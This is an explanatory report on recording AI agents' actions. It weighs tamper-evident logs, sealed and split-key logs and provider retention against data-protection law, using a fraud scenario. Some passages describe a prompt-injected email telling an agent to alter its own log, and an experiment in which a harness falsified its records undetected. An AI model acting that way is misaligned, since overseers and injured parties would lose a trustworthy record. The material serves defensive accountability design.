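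The main exception is that, under the directive's recitals, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks the means to log its operation as EU or national law requires. Once Article 12 applies, the maker of a high-risk agent without proper logging could face that presumption. The maker of a household agent wouldn't, unless another law required its product to keep logs. A court might still presume a defect if the claimant faced excessive difficulty in proving one, but the missing log wouldn't be enough by itself.

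An incident-only recorder falls between the two situations, because it briefly holds everything and then deletes most of it. An American case from 2007, *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell*, suggests how a court might see this. Film studios sued TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films. The site had switched off its logs, but its server briefly held details of each visitor's request in working memory. A federal court in California ruled that these details were stored information and ordered the site to start saving them, with visitors' internet addresses masked. The court didn't penalise the site for failing to keep earlier data.

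A court could apply the same reasoning to a rolling buffer of 50 steps. If the company had no reason on Thursday to expect a dispute, it did nothing wrong by overwriting the earlier part of the session. Once the builder's lawyer had written, a judge could order the company to save relevant sessions in full from then on. The order couldn't recover Monday's reasoning, but it might lead to a record of a second fraud.

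A company that switches its recorder off after a complaint may not have deleted anything, but a judge could well ask why it stopped making relevant records just when they became useful. A setting chosen in advance for privacy reasons, with a written explanation, would be much easier to defend.

### Which conflicts with data minimisation are real

When a statute sets the purpose of logging, the necessity test depends on what that statute requires, which removes much of the apparent conflict between logging laws and data minimisation. Article 12 requires records of events, so a company that keeps those records for six months can comply with both laws. But it can't use Article 12 to justify keeping every letter its agent reads. Incident reports and data-breach records also raise little conflict, because they seldom need a record of the whole session.

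Preservation duties are harder to reconcile with minimisation because the purpose arises after the company has collected the data, and its opponent in the case helps define it. European law limits the problem by tying preservation to what the claim needs. An American order can go further, as Wang's did when it covered data that privacy laws required the company to delete. A company bound by both systems can't rely on an American order as its legal obligation for storing data under the GDPR, which recognises only obligations under EU or member-state law. It would need another basis, such as its legitimate interest in defending itself. That basis is plausible for relevant conversations but doubtful for every user's. The exemption for European conversations removed much of this conflict in September 2025, more than four months after the order.

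The other real conflict concerns ordinary agents, for which no statute specifies what to log. Their makers and users have to decide what purpose their logs serve, and the rules on evidence give them a reason to choose a modest one, because losing a record can lead to sanctions but never making one usually doesn't. A company worried about lawsuits can therefore keep very little and cite data minimisation, even if its real aim is to leave claimants without evidence. The GDPR's security and accountability rules may require some record of how the company handles personal data, but they don't clearly require one that would explain to an unpaid builder why a payment went wrong.

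## Can a complete trace be provable without being open to routine reading?

A company can keep a full log of its agent's work, prove later that nobody has changed it, and still stop its own staff from reading it day to day. Most of the necessary cryptography dates from the 1970s to the 1990s. But cryptography alone can't prove that the log includes everything the agent did, and it doesn't resolve the objection that the company shouldn't have copied the tenants' letters at all.

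### Chaining the records

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte output from an input of any length. Because the hashes are linked, Thursday's last value, *h*₁₂₀₀, depends on every record of the session. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta, who used linked hashes to time-stamp documents.

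Suppose the property company's laptop sends *h*₁₂₀₀ to an outside time-stamping service when the session ends. The builder later complains, and a manager who wants to blame the bookkeeper edits record 1,187 to show that she approved the payment. The edit changes *h*₁₁₈₇ and every value after it, so the recalculated *h*₁₂₀₀ no longer matches the one the service holds. Removing the record would also cause a mismatch. The service receives only the 32-byte value and none of the letters.

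Without the outside deposit, the manager could recalculate the last 14 values and produce a chain with no visible break. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes more generally that if the operator controls the log, people still have to trust the operator. Deposits also have to be frequent, because the manager could edit anything the laptop hasn't yet deposited.

*Agent Flight Recorder* measured how well this works. Its system groups events into batches of 100 and publishes one hash for each batch. At Thursday's pace, a batch would close every 15 minutes. The researchers edited or deleted events at ten places in a log of 10,000. The chain alone exposed every change except the one to the final event, because no later record refers to that event. Adding the batch hashes exposed that change too. The system added about 48 microseconds per event, and publishing the hashes for Thursday's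 session on a low-cost blockchain would cost roughly three cents. If the parties can agree on a time-stamping service in advance, they don't need a blockchain.

A plain hash can reveal a short record. Anyone who suspects the hidden value is an eight-digit account number can hash all 100 million possibilities on a home computer and look for a match. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random number *r* and storing *c* = H(*r*, record). This short value, called a commitment, fixes the record's content without revealing it. To prove the content later, the company discloses the record and *r*. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, uses commitments for sensitive values so that its log needn't store personal data in bulk.

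Incident-only recorders can use the same protection. In *Dashcam, Blockchain und der Beweis im Prozess*, Mienert and Gipp (2017) presented a blockchain-based dashcam app and argued that German data protection law permits recording only if storage is tamper-proof and triggered by an event. Such an app could help a driver show that he hadn't edited a clip, but it couldn't recover footage the camera had overwritten before the collision.

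### Events that nobody logged

If the harness had failed to record Monday's change to the agent's memory, the chain would still verify. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that this is unavoidable. A history in which the agent followed every rule and one in which it also sent a forbidden email can leave identical logs, if the harness omits the email. The signatures and deposited hashes would also match, so nobody could distinguish the two histories from the log alone. A log with a single writer therefore can't prove that there were no violations, though it can help to prove that there was one.

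In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one coding agent's harness falsify its own record in 28 runs, by omitting a reply from the model or inventing a sentence. The harness's hash chain still verified every time. Another harness, SWE-agent, left out replies without any sabotage. In 19 of 28 runs, it rejected replies from the model, for example because they contained several tool calls at once, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

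The proposed remedy is a second writer that keeps a separate ledger of what passes between the harness and the model and of what the agent does to its environment. In one test, comparing this ledger with the harness's record exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The best AI model given only the harness's record detected about half of the alterations.

A complete second ledger would be a second copy of the tenants' letters. Zhao recommends storing only the fields needed for the check. For example, the model's provider could keep a hash of each request and reply. A hash with no matching entry in the company's log would reveal a gap, but nobody could recover the missing text from the hash. Dai and colleagues didn't test a ledger of hashes, and such a ledger would raise false alarms if the harness reformatted text before logging it.

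Another way to prevent omissions is to make an action impossible without a record. *Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (2023) describes Larch, a login system that splits the user's secret between her device and a log service, so that neither can log in alone. The service contributes its part only after receiving an encrypted record of the website and a mathematical proof that the record is correct. The website stays hidden from the service. A bank could split an agent's payment key in the same way, so that every payment made with that key would have a record. This wouldn't cover Monday's event, because the agent can write to its own memory without anyone else's key.

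### When someone takes over the laptop

Hidden instructions in an email might tell the agent to alter its own log. In 1999 the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a defence called forward-secure logging. The recorder protects each entry with a new key, calculates the next key from the current one as Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ), and deletes the old key. An outside party keeps the first key and can recalculate the rest. An intruder who takes over at step 400 finds K₄₀₀ but can't calculate K₃₉₉ from it, so they can't forge the earlier entries. They also can't read those entries if the recorder encrypted them.

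He can still write false entries from then on. If Monday's email had contained such instructions, forward security would have protected the log up to the moment the agent read the email. The protected part would have included the email itself if the recorder saved each input before the model acted on it. An investigator couldn't trust anything written on the laptop between then and Thursday's payment.

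*Proteus* (2026) applies the idea to device logs, using keys derived from a secret in the hardware. Each encryption key lasts up to a day, so a thief who broke in on Thursday could read Thursday's log but not Monday's. *Proteus* also replaces personal details with codes before encrypting the logs. If the owner lets a server decrypt some days' logs, the server gets only the codes, and the key then changes so that the server can't read later logs.

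Trusted hardware can give outsiders evidence that the company used the published recorder and not an altered one. A protected part of the processor signs a statement of which program is running, and a verifier checks it. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes this as future work and notes that it fails if an attacker obtains the signing key. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail that extracted such keys from server processors, using equipment that cost under $1,000. The attack requires physical access, which a laptop's owner always has, so the hardware protects least well against the owner. A recorder that she can't change also takes away some of her control over her machine.

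### Sealed logs and split keys

A sealed log is a complete log encrypted so that people can read it only under set conditions. The laptop needs only a public key to add entries, while other people hold the private key that opens them. *A Secure and Privacy-Friendly Logging Scheme* (2024) uses this method for records of who logged in to a company's systems. Several groups each hold part of the private key and combine the parts for an official investigation. They need every part, so losing one would make the log permanently unreadable.

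The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way around this problem in 1979. To require any three of five key holders to cooperate, the company takes the secret key *s*, picks random numbers *a* and *b*, and forms the curve *f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*². Each holder gets one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore *s*, which is *f*(0), but two points fit every possible value of *s*, so two holders learn nothing about it. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number. In *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026), three of five simulated regulators could decrypt a record in under 200 milliseconds on average. The main drawbacks are that the scheme takes up the key holders' time and that they may disagree.

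The property company could give a director, a staff representative and an outside accountant one share of the key each, and require any two shares to open the log. It might let them open it only after a documented loss, and only for the sessions that led to the loss. Software can't reliably judge whether a case meets that condition, so the arrangement depends on the key holders. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) examines a partial check on them, in which each holder's program verifies that a request appears in a log of requests before acting on it. The people affected can then find out that someone opened their data, but the design still assumes that enough of the holders behave correctly.

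The key holders can open part of a trace and leave the rest sealed. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives a separate key for each event, so a company can disclose three events out of a thousand. *TRUST* (2026) gives each auditor the keys to only one piece of an agent's work and the steps immediately before it. If Thursday's record refers to Monday's email, the key holders could open that one step without opening the other messages. Without the reference, they would have to open and search most of Monday's log. A court could also demand the key to a whole batch, and anyone with that key can derive the keys to all the events in it.

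A log is harder to check for violations when nobody can read it. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) proposes that an outside service score each action while it is still encrypted. The company's own system would then decrypt the score and decide whether to allow the action. A specialist firm could then run the trigger without seeing the tenants' letters, provided the encrypted calculation is accurate enough to produce the same decisions as an unencrypted one.

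### Proving a single message

When a user reports abuse, some chat services can verify the reported message even though they could not read it when it was sent. They use a technique called message franking, which Facebook introduced in 2016 for encrypted conversations. The sender's app uses a random number to make a commitment to the message, and includes that number in the encrypted text. Facebook's server sees only the commitment, which it stamps with the time and the parties' identities. If the recipient reports the message, her app discloses the text, the random number and the stamp. Facebook can then check that this sender sent the message, while the rest of the conversation stays private.

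An agent's recorder could ask an outside service to timestamp a commitment for every item the agent reads. The user could then prove to her bank that the forged email had reached her agent on Monday without showing it the other 59 messages. She would have to keep the email and the random number used in its commitment, because the timestamp alone can't restore them. Because she chooses what to disclose, she could also leave out a message from the real builder warning of fraud.

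The details of the encryption matter too. In 2018 Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues found that a sender could use Facebook's system to send an abusive picture that the recipient could see but not report. Facebook's method of encrypting attachments let one encrypted file open as two different pictures under two keys. Facebook fixed the flaw.

### Keeping everything for 30 days

A provider can instead keep every session briefly and extend the period only for sessions that its software flags. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer some business customers zero data retention, which exempted some of OpenAI's customers from the court's preservation order. Even with zero retention, Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*, so zero retention works much like an incident-only recorder on the provider's side.

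Since June 2026 Anthropic has required that conversations with its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of variations of a prompt hoping that one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log that they can't alter records each access.

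OpenAI took the opposite position in August. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it kept the option for eligible customers and previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect misuse across several interactions without ending zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported OpenAI's example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access. Customers investigate the alerts in their own systems. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, and would then keep their content in encrypted logs that its staff can't review unless the law requires it.

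Anthropic has since announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under the plan, a customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of activity and sends any flags to the customer's staff. The company planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, it offers eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models.

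Such a system keeps the letters away from the provider's staff, but it gives the employer more control over the bookkeeper's log. Retention periods also vary between products from the same provider. Anthropic keeps transcripts of agents run on its Managed Agents service until the customer deletes them. Its Compliance API, which gives organisations access to their own records, stores transcripts from work apps such as Claude Code for six years by default.

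If the agent used a model with 30-day retention, the provider's copy of Monday's session would last until 9 December. That might be enough if the builder complained quickly. But the provider's classifiers are meant to detect serious misuse such as cyberattacks, so they probably wouldn't flag an invoice paid to the wrong account. Even if they flagged Thursday's session, Monday's would be kept longer only if the system traced the memory entry back to it and extended its retention too.

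### Who holds the evidence?

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows what can happen when a product's maker controls the incident record. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had bent down to look for his phone and said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to Electrek (2025), which is critical of Tesla's conduct, the car sent a "collision snapshot" of its camera and sensor data to the company within about three minutes. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

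For years Tesla said it didn't have the snapshot. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that in October 2024 a hacker hired by the plaintiffs found the deleted data in a copy of the car's computer memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company hadn't thought it had the data and then discovered that it did. A manager of the Autopilot team testified that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, according to Law360.

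Judge Beth Bloom didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering them. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and liable for $243 million. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, listed Tesla's appeal to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit as pending.

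The confirmation in the car's memory did part of what a deposited hash does by proving that a record had existed and that Tesla had received it. But a hash can't restore lost data, and the plaintiffs were lucky that the car hadn't overwritten its copy. Both sides then used the recovered video, Tesla to argue that the driver had had time to react and the plaintiffs to argue that the car had failed to warn him.

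An agent's maker could avoid such a dispute by leaving an encrypted copy of each record with the user and keeping only the hash. The user would have the evidence, and the maker could detect any changes to it. In an office, the employer would probably hold the record, so the bookkeeper or her representative should receive the hash.

### Sealed collection is still collection

The tenant whose letter mentions her asthma can argue that the company had no reason to copy the letter, however well it encrypted the copy. European case law gives her argument considerable support.

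In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU struck down an EU directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records covered who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The court held that keeping the data interfered with people's privacy whether or not anyone looked at them, and that it could make people feel they were under constant surveillance. A full-session log is more revealing in one respect, because it includes the text of the letters.

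Encryption and split keys restrict access, but in two 2022 cases, from Ireland and Germany, the court ruled that even strict access rules can't remedy the interference caused by general retention. The German law required companies to keep location data for four weeks and most other communications data for ten weeks, and the court still rejected it. A 30-day retention period therefore isn't automatically short enough.

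The court does accept narrower measures against serious crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed targeted retention, which covers particular groups of people or places, and expedited retention, in which an authority orders a provider to freeze data it already holds. The property company's equivalents would be keeping full logs only of payment sessions and stopping deletion once somebody reports a loss. Stopping deletion would help with Monday's email only if the log still existed at that point.

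The company can reply that these cases were about governments ordering the retention of a whole population's data for the police, while it wants to log one agent in one office and can limit that log to risky sessions. It can also cite a 2024 ruling on French anti-piracy law, in which the court accepted general retention of internet addresses provided that companies kept them strictly separate from other data, so that nobody could build a profile of anyone. How data are stored can therefore affect whether collecting them is lawful. But an internet address reveals much less than a letter about someone's health, and the GDPR's necessity test still applies to the company.

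The sealed record of Monday's session could also clear the bookkeeper if the manager blames her. That is a good reason to seal the evidence instead of deleting it, though the record that protects her intrudes mostly on the tenants.

Apple's abandoned photo-scanning plan shows that a technical limit on disclosure may not satisfy critics. The phone would have attached an encrypted voucher to every uploaded photo, and vouchers for photos that matched a list of images would have given Apple shares of a key, much as in Shamir's scheme. Apple could have reconstructed the key only after reaching a threshold of about 30 matches. It estimated that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had made unrelated images with the same fingerprint. The cryptography also would not have stopped Apple from changing the list or the threshold.

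A company could likewise rewrite the rules for its sealed log. Giving outsiders shares of the key offers some protection, because the company couldn't open old records without their help. But *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), a paper by fifteen computer scientists, argued that any system for special access to encrypted data adds complexity and gives attackers a valuable target. The key holders in the office would be such a target, although their keys would open one company's logs rather than a nation's messages.

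A threshold such as Apple's also works better for repeated misuse than for one-off accidents. If a trigger wrongly flags 1% of innocent sessions, and its errors are independent, a user with 100 innocent sessions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm but only an 8% chance of three or more. Opening the log only after three alarms would keep most innocent users' logs sealed, but it would keep Thursday's log sealed too, because the agent paid the wrong account only once.

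### Are hashes and encrypted logs personal data?

An encrypted log is still personal data for a company that can obtain the key. The company therefore needs a legal basis and a deletion date for it, just as it would for a readable one.

It is less clear whether an outside service that holds only hashes holds personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU agency had collected comments from people affected by a bank's failure and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The CJEU held that coded data aren't necessarily personal data for every recipient, because the answer depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. But the agency could identify them, so it had to tell them in advance who would receive their data. By that reasoning, a time-stamping service that holds only random-looking commitments may hold no personal data, but the company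 should still mention the service in its privacy notice.

The EDPB is cautious about permanent storage. In its draft guidelines on blockchain, published in April 2025, it warns that hashed and encrypted personal data generally remain personal data. It prefers designs that keep the data off the blockchain and publish at most a commitment or a similar proof. Once the company has deleted both the record and the random number, nobody can link a well-designed commitment to a person. A plain hash of an account number doesn't give that protection, because anyone could still guess the number.

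Deleting the content of old entries doesn't have to break the chain of records. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes and the decisions made, so an auditor can still check the sequence. However, *Agent Flight Recorder* warns that deleting one event's encryption key achieves nothing while the batch key that generates it still exists.

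### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who can read the content | Does it reveal omissions? | Does it reveal later changes? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with outside deposit | Whoever can already read the log | No | Yes, once deposited | A few cents per session |
| Second writer | The second writer too, unless it keeps only hashes | Yes, for anything that passes through it | Yes | A separate system to run |
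| Payment key that requires a record | Only the holder of the record's key | Prevents them for payments made with that key | Yes, if the log service keeps the record | The bank's cooperation |
| Forward-secure keys | Holders of the first key, if the log is encrypted | No | Yes, for entries made before a break-in | Managing the keys |
| Trusted hardware | Depends on the encryption | Makes it harder to bypass the recorder | Yes, unless someone extracts the signing key | Special hardware and less control for the owner |
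| Sealed log with split keys | Nobody until enough holders agree | No | Only if combined with a hash chain | The holders' time and the risk of lost keys |
| Message franking | Whoever receives the disclosed message | No | Yes, for that message | The user must keep the message |
| 30-day retention by the provider | The provider's software, and reviewers if flagged | Only for calls to the model | Depends on the provider | Storage, and late complaints find nothing |

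The property company could combine several of these. It could keep a chained index of the agent's actions and memory sources, store the hashes outside the company, and seal the full logs of payment sessions and memory changes for 60 days, with two of three keys needed to open them. The bank's records would show any payments missing from the agent's records. This would preserve Monday's evidence and keep the bookkeeper's manager from browsing her work. The tenants would still be better off if the agent had access only to a folder of invoices.
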